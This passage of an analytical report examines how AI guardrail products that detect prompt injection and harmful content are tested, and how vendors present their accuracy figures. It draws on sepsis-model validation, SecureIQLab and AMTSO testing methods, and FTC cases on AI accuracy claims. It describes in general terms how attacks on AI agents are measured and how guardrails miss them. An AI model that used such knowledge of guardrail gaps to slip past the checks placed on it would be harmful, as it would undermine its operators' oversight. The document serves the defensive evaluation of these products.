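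*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Several cover exactly what guardrail vendors tend to leave out:

- who labelled the data, how experienced they were, and whether they could see the product's results
- whether the researchers set the threshold in advance or found it by exploring the data
- how they handled unclear results and missing data
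- a full table of the product's results against the reference standard, with margins of error
- whether the condition is as common in the dataset as it would be in real use
- who funded the study, and any commercial interests

Lakera, AWS and NeuralTrust would all fail the first of these. The full table would help buyers most, because they could use it to calculate the catch rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, and then recalculate the predictive value for their own base rate.

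STARD governs how studies are reported and doesn't forbid bad methods. A vendor that wrote "we took our attacks from the log of prompts our product had blocked" would satisfy the item on data sources, but its catch rate would still be worthless. Few vendors would want to publish that sentence, though, so having to disclose their methods may lead some to design better tests.

Medical researchers often do not follow these rules. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations that Lijmer and colleagues examined met all eight of their criteria, and only one of the 487 studies in the 2006 analysis had no design flaw. *AI in Healthcare* mentions findings that only a fraction of published medical AI studies fully follow good reporting practice. One team that completed the STARD-AI checklist for its own study left nine entries blank, including those for planned sample size, funding and commercial interests. The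 team may have given some of these details elsewhere, but the blanks show readers what to ask about. Omissions are harder to notice in a vendor's data sheet, which has no blank entries to mark them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they did so before anyone had evaluated it independently.

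Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With alerts set to fire at a score of 6, their counts give this table:

| | Alert | No alert |
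|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

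Staff could not easily notice the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a whole population. A security team has the same difficulty with a guardrail, because it sees the alarms but not the attacks that got through.

### Why Epic's figure was so much higher

The reference standard explains most of the discrepancy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified sepsis from hospital billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But the model used antibiotics as an input. The test was therefore partly circular, because a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics gave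 the model a clue and also helped set the answer it was judged against.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and changed only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | Area under the ROC curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
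|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a model has less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored what doctors had ordered. Between the second and third conditions, its area fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that it had been relying on doctors' suspicions.

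A guardrail test can leak the answer in the same way. If the guardrail reads the whole conversation, including the assistant's reply, it can identify many attacks from the words "I can't help with that". It would score well on attacks that the assistant had already refused and add little protection against the rest. A tester can check for this by separately scoring the attacks that succeed when the guardrail is off.

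### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their threshold was too low for attending physicians and nurses, and a higher one would reduce false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

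The objection about the threshold is weak. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold, so no choice of threshold could explain a fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. According to Kamran and colleagues, Epic itself recommended a threshold between five and eight.

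The point about the 183 patients is better. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts, and a hospital could reasonably decide that preventing a death from sepsis is worth 38 quick checks. But it could decide that only once it knew the number, which outside researchers had to supply.

Singh said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He didn't accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

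The result also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83, although some of that range reflects differences in method, such as those Kamran and colleagues tested. Conditions can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, because nurses were receiving too many.

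### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic had started work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the work. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. Epic said the definition hadn't existed when it developed the first model, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so the company had time to check the model against it before selling it.

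Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the old version at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose a threshold for each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Area under the ROC curve | Threshold needed | False positive rate | Alerts that were right |
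|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, which this time agree well with the outside results. So a vendor's numbers can be sound, and a public definition of the condition makes them much easier to check. But hospitals couldn't trace Epic's figures through the study's reference list, because the researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source.

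The thresholds are the most useful column for a guardrail buyer. Each hospital had already adjusted the model to its own historical data. Even so, one hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that another caught at 37. A vendor's recommended threshold may work just as unevenly across customers.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, so they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%. A guardrail can have similar gaps, such as files that are too long to scan or languages it doesn't support, and a tester who drops those items will overstate its protection.

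The result may also be slightly too favorable to the model. Sepsis-3, as applied here, counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates didn't rise after the hospitals switched models.

The old product stayed in use after better evidence became available. In August 2025, four years after the first critical study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version and 95 were using the new one.

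### When the sponsor's product wins

Researchers have studied the effect of company funding more thoroughly for drugs than for diagnostic tests. In 2006, Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that about nine out of ten company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug overall. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on which company funded the trial, so the results couldn't all be right. The seven guardrail vendors' comparisons conflict in the same way, because each vendor came first in its own.

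Heres and colleagues pointed to choices that could favor a sponsor's drug without anyone falsifying data, such as the dose of the rival drug, the kinds of patient admitted, and the wording of the conclusions. Guardrail vendors make equivalent choices in their own comparisons.

A Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies. Standard assessments of study quality didn't explain the difference. Relying on QUADAS alone is therefore risky, because a vendor's test could pass all four domains and still be the only favourable one of several the vendor ran. But sponsorship doesn't prove that a result is wrong, since companies also tend to pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will do well.

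### Where the comparison with medicine fails

If a medical test catches 90% of cases this year and the patients stay much the same, it will probably catch about 90% next year. Some germs do mutate until a test no longer detects them, but people attacking a guardrail deliberately look for ways past it and share the ones that work. A guardrail's catch rate can therefore collapse once someone publishes a bypass, even if its evaluation met every medical standard.

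Guardrail testers can get test cases more easily than medical researchers can. Wong, Currey and colleagues needed 227,091 hospital visits to collect 7,401 cases of sepsis, and they couldn't produce more on demand. A guardrail tester can write thousands of attacks, send the same ones to every product and repeat the test whenever a vendor releases an update. The danger is that testers can easily rely on these artificial cases and never use real traffic, whereas medical researchers have to study real patients, with all their odd combinations of symptoms.

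Medical validation is also too slow to copy directly. The first outside study of Epic's original model, at Michigan, came three years after the model's release, and the first large study of the second version across several health systems took more than three years. Check Point updates its guardrail's detection models daily, so the product would change hundreds of times during a three-year study. Guardrail testers would need a fixed, automated method that they rerun on each important update.

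Regulators can enforce some of medicine's rules. A company that wants the FDA to authorise a diagnostic product has to show the agency its evidence, and the agency has published guidance on errors such as incorporation bias. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* describes a different sepsis product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose area under the ROC curve was 0.85 on the data its developers built it from and 0.81 on outside data. That is a much smaller drop than the Epic model's, although we can't conclude from one product that regulation was the cause. Even with regulation, hospitals can come to depend on a product before anyone checks it, as they did with Epic's first model. Singh called for more oversight of clinical software after his team's findings. Guardrail buyers generally have no such agency, so they have to ask for the evidence themselves.

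## Who tests guardrails independently today, and how independent are they?

A guardrail's maker can influence an outside test by paying for it, supplying the attacks, choosing the settings or stopping the tester from publishing a bad result. A test can avoid one of these influences but not another, so buyers need to know which ones apply, even when a vendor calls the test "independent".

### SecureIQLab's test of AI firewalls

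SecureIQLab is a commercial testing laboratory in Austin, Texas. Its plan for a public comparison of guardrails, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists 18 products that the lab considered, including Check Point's Lakera, Google's Model Armor, and products from F5 and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies. The list leaves out Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails, the two that vendors most often compare their own products with, so the results couldn't settle the disagreement over how well those two work.

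Of the plan's 32 scenarios, eight cover what users send, 13 cover what the model sends back, and three cover the documents it retrieves. The remaining eight test for false positives with harmless items, such as security training material that discusses prompt injection, a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, and a long contract. Few vendors publish such tests. But all eight scenarios use items that resemble attacks or other forbidden content, so the false positive rate will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic.

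SecureIQLab describes the aim of each scenario but doesn't say how many items it contains. Keeping the attacks secret stops vendors from preparing for them, but publishing the number of items wouldn't help vendors cheat, and readers need that number to calculate margins of error.

SecureIQLab says it will test each product in its "vendor-recommended default" configuration, without custom tuning. This stops the tester from favouring one product, but a product's default and recommended settings can differ, as Lakera's do. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera's strict default wrongly flagged most of the provocative but harmless requests. Several of SecureIQLab's harmless scenarios are similarly provocative, so Lakera's result could depend on the choice of setting. Under the laboratory's plan, however, vendors can comment on their configuration before testing starts, and the laboratory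 promises to disclose any departure from the defaults.

### A score that isn't a catch rate

SecureIQLab gives a product full marks for an attack that it both blocks and logs. A block without a log earns 75%, a log without a block earns 25%, and a complete miss earns nothing. Four imaginary products show what this does to the totals:

| Product | What it does with 100 attacks | Attacks stopped | Score |
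|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocks and logs 70, only logs the other 30 | 70% | 77.5% |
| B | Blocks all 100, logs none | 100% | 75% |
| C | Blocks and logs 75, misses 25 | 75% | 75% |
| D | Logs all 100, blocks none | 0% | 25% |

Product A scores higher than product B even though A lets 30 attacks through and B lets none through. Giving some credit for logs is reasonable, because a security team can't investigate an attack it never hears about. But a buyer who reads 75% as the catch rate could overestimate or underestimate it badly. The laboratory also plans to weight results by "risk impact and enterprise relevance", but the plan doesn't give the weights. The laboratory could easily publish the share of attacks blocked next to the combined score.

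### Who pays, and who can withdraw

SecureIQLab says it is funding the test itself and that taking part won't influence the scores. After the test, vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. According to *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap*, SecureIQLab also awards badges in four grades, from "Leader" down to "Upcomer", which vendors display on their websites and in advertising.

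SecureIQLab's income still comes partly from the companies it tests. A vendor with a good result has much more reason to buy than one with a bad result, so the laboratory has a motive to satisfy several vendors in each test. Its record suggests that it doesn't give everyone a good result, though. In its *Advanced Cloud Firewall (ACFW) v1.6 CyberRisk Comparative Report* (2024), which covered conventional network firewalls for cloud systems, Amazon's product scored 45.8% for security and Netgate's scored 16.8%.

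The same report lists 12 vendors, but for Barracuda and Sophos it prints "Contact SecureIQLab" instead of scores, without giving a reason. The ten published security scores average 67.4%. The average for all 12 would be 59.5% if the other two products had each scored 20%, and 72.0% if they had each scored 95%.

The 2026 plan for guardrails is more open about withdrawals. A vendor can ask to leave only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. The report will still list vendors that leave, as "Participant, not tested" if they leave before the configuration stage ends and "Tested, not published" if they leave after testing.

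The second label at least shows buyers that a result exists. However, vendors can apply until the end of the dispute period, so they can see their scores first. The public-interest ground is also vague, and could cover a weak reason as well as a good one, such as a serious flaw that attackers would exploit. The laboratory decides whether to accept the application and has discretion over the label's wording, so a reader who sees "Tested, not published" should ask which of the three grounds applied.

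### Did the results appear?

The plan set publication for 20 July 2026. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test's entry in the public register of the standards body AMTSO, gives the same date. Searches found no published results, although the laboratory may have released them somewhere less visible. A delay wouldn't be unusual, since SecureIQLab published its cloud firewall comparison five months after it finished testing in October 2025.

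Buyers looking for the guardrail test results could easily find the wrong ones. In August, F5 (2026) announced that it had placed in SecureIQLab's "Leader" tier, but the test covered web application protection. The guardrail test plan also carries the cloud firewall test's identification number, while AMTSO's register lists the plan under a different number.

### How a winner advertised an earlier test

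The cloud firewall test that SecureIQLab published in March 2026 shows what may happen to the guardrail results once vendors start using them. The figures on the web page for the full report, *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report*, don't match those in the laboratory's own press release (SecureIQLab, 2026). The page gives the spread between the best and worst products but not their scores, which come from a news summary, BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026).

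| Security score | Press release | Report page and news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 98.5% | 99.07% |
| Lowest | 36.3% | 44.81% |
| Average | 66.7% | 64.55% |
| Spread | 62 points | 54 points |

Rounding can't explain these differences. In the second set, the highest and lowest scores are both higher than in the first, yet the average is lower, so some products in between must have scored worse. One of the 12 enrolled vendors didn't complete the test, but dropping the lowest-scoring product would have raised the average. The laboratory may have changed its weights or corrected an error, but it doesn't explain the difference on either of its two pages. The second set is probably the one in the full report, because the winner advertises the same highest score and average.

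That winner was Palo Alto Networks. Its advertisement, *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door*, compares its score with the average and adds, "We crushed the next closest vendor by nearly 20 points!" A longer article from Palo Alto Networks (2026) limits this claim to a lead over the next closest "Leader" competitor, which scored 79.52%.

The missing word matters because SecureIQLab assigns its tiers on both security and ease of operation. A product that was secure but hard to manage could have scored above 79.52% and still missed the Leader tier. The advertisement may be true, since every Leader in the 2024 test scored higher on security than every other product. But someone who reads only the advertisement can't tell that the claim might apply to only some of the tested products.

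Comparing a product with the average also makes its lead look larger than it is, because the weakest products pull the average down. The comparison doesn't help a buyer choose between two good products.

The advertisement also claims "a perfect 100% false-positive avoidance score" without saying how many harmless cases the test included. The false positive rates in the 2024 report, 0.0%, 0.4% and 1.3%, suggest that year's test had roughly 230, since they would fit zero, one and three errors. If so, a product with a perfect score could still have a false positive rate as high as about 1.3% (the 95% upper bound). SecureIQLab's text lists three products with perfect scores, but its table shows four, so even an outside laboratory's summary needs checking against its data.

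### The same laboratory working for a sponsor

Palo Alto Networks had also commissioned a test from the laboratory four years earlier. SecureIQLab's *Next-Generation Firewall Command & Control Prevention Comparative Report* (2022) measured how well firewalls blocked Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool that criminals had also started using. Three of the four vendors appeared again in the 2024 comparison, which covered a much wider range of attacks:

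| Vendor | Attacks blocked, 2022 test for Palo Alto Networks | Security score, 2024 public test |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Fortinet | 20.0% | 92.2% |
| Check Point | 18.9% | 82.1% |
| Cisco | 13.3% | Not included |

The sponsor's score hardly changed, while Fortinet's and Check Point's rose by more than 60 points. The gap doesn't measure bias, because the two columns measure different things and the products had changed in the meantime. But the 2022 report explains how an honest laboratory could reach such a lopsided result.

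Firewalls typically recognised Cobalt Strike by fixed patterns in its network traffic. Palo Alto Networks had just launched a feature to detect traffic that attackers had altered to avoid those patterns, and it commissioned the test to measure that feature's value. Most of the 469 attacks used publicly known traffic profiles or randomly generated ones. Check Point's firewall blocked 37.2% of the known profiles and 3.0% of the random ones, so a test with fewer random profiles would have given it a much better total.

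The laboratory named the sponsor on the cover, described the attacks and warned that other settings might have changed the results. It also said it had tested only the traffic between an infected machine and its attacker, not the original break-in. Its conclusion about that traffic may well be right. But the sponsor's main advantage was choosing what the laboratory tested, and disclosing the funding doesn't remove that advantage.

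### F5's two guardrail tests

F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails product, which usually means it paid for the test, although F5 doesn't say so. F5 also says it had no part in designing or running the test. SecureIQLab sent 19,679 attacks in ten categories, and F5 (2026) reports that the guardrail blocked 19,356 of them (98.36%).

With that many attacks, chance would account for only about 0.2 percentage points either way, or more if many of the attacks were variations on the same few prompts.

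A larger problem is that F5's public accounts of this test give no false positive rate. F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security* advises buyers to expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and "false-positive tradeoffs". F5's own headline figures don't meet that standard. The full report, which F5 offers for download, may contain more.

The laboratory tested the guardrail again as an addition to F5's protection for web applications, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless items with normal business traffic in the background. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, whereas the guardrail had blocked 99.33% in the first test, so the share that got through was about seven times as high (5% instead of 0.67%). F5 reported both results in one article. The product, laboratory and vendor were the same, so the gap is most likely due to the different attacks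 and set-up. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have a more optimistic view of the product.

The second test usefully compares F5's web protection with and without the guardrail. Against attacks on language models, web protection scored 19% alone and 97% with the guardrail. The guardrail therefore accounted for most of the combined score, but web protection was never designed to recognise prompt injection, so it was an easy baseline to beat. F5 reports that the web firewall avoided 93.4% of false positives but gives no such figure for the guardrail.

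The list for SecureIQLab's public guardrail test includes products from 18 vendors, among them F5 and Palo Alto Networks. In its plan, SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts of interest "related to the selection of vendors". That may be true, but buyers probably also want to know which of the vendors have been its clients. SecureIQLab could add a column to the list showing this.

### AMTSO's draft rules for testing agent security

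AMTSO's general standard doesn't prescribe how to test, but its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) gives much more guidance on how to test products that protect AI agents. Contributors to the guidelines come from vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and from laboratories including AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. The document is a draft for review (version 0.1, dated 18 June 2026).

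The most important rule in AMTSO's guidance is that an attack normally counts only if it succeeds when the security product is absent or switched off. AMTSO recommends checking this both before and after the main test, because the model or one of the agent's tools may have changed in between.

Under a related AMTSO rule, when the AI model refuses an attack by itself, the tester should record the refusal but give the security product no credit for it. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to an agent. The model refuses 60 without help, and the guardrail stops 20 of the other 40. The guardrail's score is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A careless tester would report that the system blocked 80% of attacks and let the vendor advertise that figure.

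The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In the Auto Mode test, for example, hardly any attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded even with the safeguards off, so almost none would count. A tester would have to find stronger attacks or put the guardrail in front of a weaker model, and results from a weaker model would be less relevant to customers who use a stronger one.

A vendor could also fairly object that a guardrail should flag a malicious instruction whether or not the current model would obey it, since the customer may later switch models. AMTSO suggests that an attack that can't succeed may still be useful as a harmless or control case, but a tester who followed this literally might count a sensible warning as a false positive. A better test would report both the share of all malicious texts that the guardrail recognises and the share of working attacks that it stops.

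AMTSO's other recommendations address several weaknesses of existing tests:

- Testers should disclose where the attacks came from and avoid taking too many from any one vendor.
- They should report false positives separately, so that a good overall score can't hide them.
- If a product notices an attack but doesn't stop the harm, they should count that separately from prevention.
- They should repeat runs where results vary and publish how often each outcome occurred.
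- They should rely on evidence they can observe, such as whether data reached a server they control, in preference to a vendor's own account of what its product did.

SecureIQLab's guardrail plan, written three months earlier, doesn't fully match AMTSO's advice. It combines prevention and detection in one score and lists its false positive scenarios under the same heading as its attacks. If all 32 scenarios counted equally, a guardrail that blocked and logged everything would score 75%, even though nobody could use it. Its description of the attack tests also doesn't mention running each attack with the guardrail off. The plan excludes firewalls built only for agents, so it covers somewhat different products from AMTSO's advice, but the reasons behind that advice apply to both.

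The draft guidelines say testers should judge a product against what its maker claims. If the maker never claimed to inspect images, for example, testers shouldn't mark the product down for missing attacks hidden in them. This is fair to the vendor, but it also lets a company raise its score by claiming less, without improving the product. Buyers who compare two products under these guidelines should therefore read the scope of each claim before they look at the scores.

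AMTSO also expects testers to build realistic agents, reset them between runs, repeat the runs and keep full records in case of disputes. A small laboratory may not be able to afford this unless vendors help pay.

### NSS Labs' white paper

NSS Labs, which closed in 2020, is active again. In March 2026, it announced two white papers on AI security and, a few days later, a programme to test AI protection products. Its lead partner in the programme is Keysight, which makes test equipment.

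The white paper on guardrails recommends capabilities for buyers to evaluate and ways to test them. According to Business Wire, these capabilities include detecting threats in user inputs, preventing leaks in model outputs, and controlling agents. The paper also recommends independent testing with realistic attacks.

F5's *Setting the standard* lists F5, AWS and Microsoft as collaborators, and all three sell guardrails. F5 argues that these companies see attacks and failures that most vendors never encounter, and calls the paper "not a vendor pitch". Their experience is relevant, and nothing in the recommendations above obviously favours their products.

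Whoever writes the list of necessary capabilities influences which products look complete, even if the scoring is fair. A large supplier that bundles input filters, leak prevention and agent controls would do well on a long list, while a small company with an excellent prompt-injection detector would seem to have gaps. If NSS Labs uses the framework for its own tests, it could reduce this risk by asking smaller vendors and buyers to comment, and by publishing what each of the three companies contributed.

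### Academic and public-sector tests

Researchers who don't sell a guardrail have fewer reasons to favour one. BELLS-O, the publicly funded comparison by Waibl and colleagues, reports false positives and speed as well as catch rates. It can therefore show drawbacks that a vendor might leave out, such as Lakera's many false positives at its default setting.

Neutral funding doesn't settle which settings a tester should use. Testing Lakera at its default was defensible, because many customers never change a default. Testing a recommended setting as well would have shown buyers how much of the problem they could fix themselves.

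GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission released in 2024, combines 40 existing safety datasets and provides software that runs guardrail models on all of them. Anyone can repeat the test, and the results don't depend on one team's idea of an attack. The disadvantage is that vendors can train on the same public datasets, which would contaminate the results.

### Comparisons by companies with something else to sell

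Unit 42's *A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of LLM Content Filtering* compares the built-in guardrails of three major cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which has a competing guardrail that the study doesn't include. The study measures both the harmful prompts that get through and the harmless ones that the guardrails block, while many vendors don't measure both.

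Palo Alto Networks still benefits if readers conclude that the built-in guardrails aren't enough, since they may then buy an additional one. The study would therefore be more persuasive if it had found that the built-in guardrails were good enough for most customers. But its evidence that a particular prompt got past a particular filter can still be sound, because other people can try the same prompt.

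Mindgard sells security testing, so its criticism of vendors' accuracy figures calls for the same caution. Buyers can use either company's specific findings without accepting its advice on what to buy next.

### Five ways to compare the testers' independence

The table below compares the tests on five points. The right to hold back results deserves particular attention because an unpublished test usually leaves no trace, while readers of a careful report can at least see whether the tester chose odd attacks or unfair settings.

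| Test | Who paid | Who chose the cases | Who labelled them | Who chose the settings | Who could hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureIQLab's guardrail test | The laboratory, which sells marketing rights afterwards | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory, using vendors' defaults | The laboratory, if a vendor asks on one of three grounds |
| F5's guardrail test | Not stated; F5 engaged the laboratory | The laboratory, according to F5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
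| BELLS-O | A grant from a UK government body | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |
| GuardBench | The European Commission | The researchers, from public datasets | Mostly the datasets' creators | The researchers | The researchers |
| Unit 42's comparison | Palo Alto Networks, a competitor | Unit 42 | Unit 42 | Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks |

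## What does the law require behind an accuracy claim?

A guardrail vendor that advertises an accuracy figure in the United States must already have evidence for it, though it can decline to commission an outside test and can often keep a bad result private. US law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats any objective claim as implying that the advertiser had a reasonable basis for it at the time. A vendor that advertises a guessed catch rate breaks this rule even if a later test proves the guess right.

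"Catches 98% of attacks" is an objective claim because someone could test it, while "industry-leading protection" may be too vague for the rule to cover. How much evidence a company needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and what better evidence would cost. If a company advertises that "tests prove" a claim, it must have at least those tests.

In recent orders against AI companies, the FTC has asked for "competent and reliable" evidence. It defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The definition doesn't specify a minimum number of test items or who should label them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. Guardrail testers have few generally accepted methods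 to cite, since even AMTSO's guidelines for agent security are a draft.

No published FTC or state case appears to concern a guardrail's accuracy figures. The four closest cases involve other AI products, and all ended in settlements. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, so most of what is known about the evidence behind their claims comes from the authorities' allegations.

### Figures without enough testing behind them

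Workado's product is the most similar to a guardrail, because it classifies text. Workado advertised that the product could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the developers of the model behind it had trained or tuned the model only for academic text, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Workado hadn't created or trained the model itself and hadn't tested the accuracy claim, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

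The FTC says the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. In an FTC press release, one of its officials called this "no better than a coin toss", but that comparison may be unfair. The 53% seems to cover only AI-generated text, and a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human writing. If the model flagged only 1% of human writing, it would be right about 76% of the time on an even mix of the two. The FTC's analysis gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how accurate the model was overall. Workado's claim would still have been unlawful if the company had no evidence for it.

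A guardrail vendor could make the same mistake by packaging a free model and advertising its score on public datasets without testing it on the kind of text customers handle.

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a much more ambitious figure, a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the Texas attorney general found this figure "likely inaccurate".

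To support that rate under the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample from. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately, and the settlement didn't establish who was right.

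### Claims that buyers can read in two ways

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and included technology to ensure that it "cannot be fooled" by a photo or video. In presentations to trade customers, the company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

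The FTC's *Complaint* compares these claims with public results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that tests facial recognition. IntelliVision's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and its algorithms weren't among the best 100 on one measure of missed matches. The company had trained them on images of about 100,000 people, plus variants of those images made with software. It had tested whether photos and videos could fool its system, but not enough to support an unqualified claim that they couldn't.

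Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, later the FTC's chairman, explained his vote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He said people disagree about what "bias" means and that he wasn't choosing a definition. Because IntelliVision hadn't defined the term either, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. One reasonable interpretation was that the software had equal error rates across groups, but its error rates differed.

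The same reasoning could apply to Lakera's "99.8% Detection Accuracy", which its data sheet doesn't define. A vendor can reduce this legal risk by defining its terms.

### A "fully independent" test

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, the company claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the FTC says, the scanners had a "50% false alarm rate". The agency didn't specify in its press release whether this meant half of all alarms or half of all scans, which would have very different consequences for a school.

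The FTC also objected to how Evolv described a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv called the centre "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to the summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. It had also sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. Guardrail vendors can lawfully pay for tests, but this case suggests that they take a legal risk if they help edit the results and then call the tester independent.

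The court order, filed with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they could have found the problems themselves.

### Who gets to see the evidence

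The final Workado order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, has the most detailed requirements for a classifier. If Workado makes another claim about its detector's effectiveness, it must keep records of the evidence, including:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the test data, its sources and the share of items in each class
- any steps taken to keep training and test data separate
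- the reasons why the data suits the product's expected use
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices (tables of the four possible outcomes)

Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. A guardrail buyer would want almost everything on this list, but Workado has to show it only to the FTC, and only when the FTC asks for it.

The FTC seems to have considered making some of the evidence public. Its analysis of the proposed order describes a duty to post a statement about the evidence within a day of making a claim, but that duty is missing from both the FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) and the final version. Both still refer to a "Public Statement" provision that neither contains, so someone probably removed it late in the drafting.

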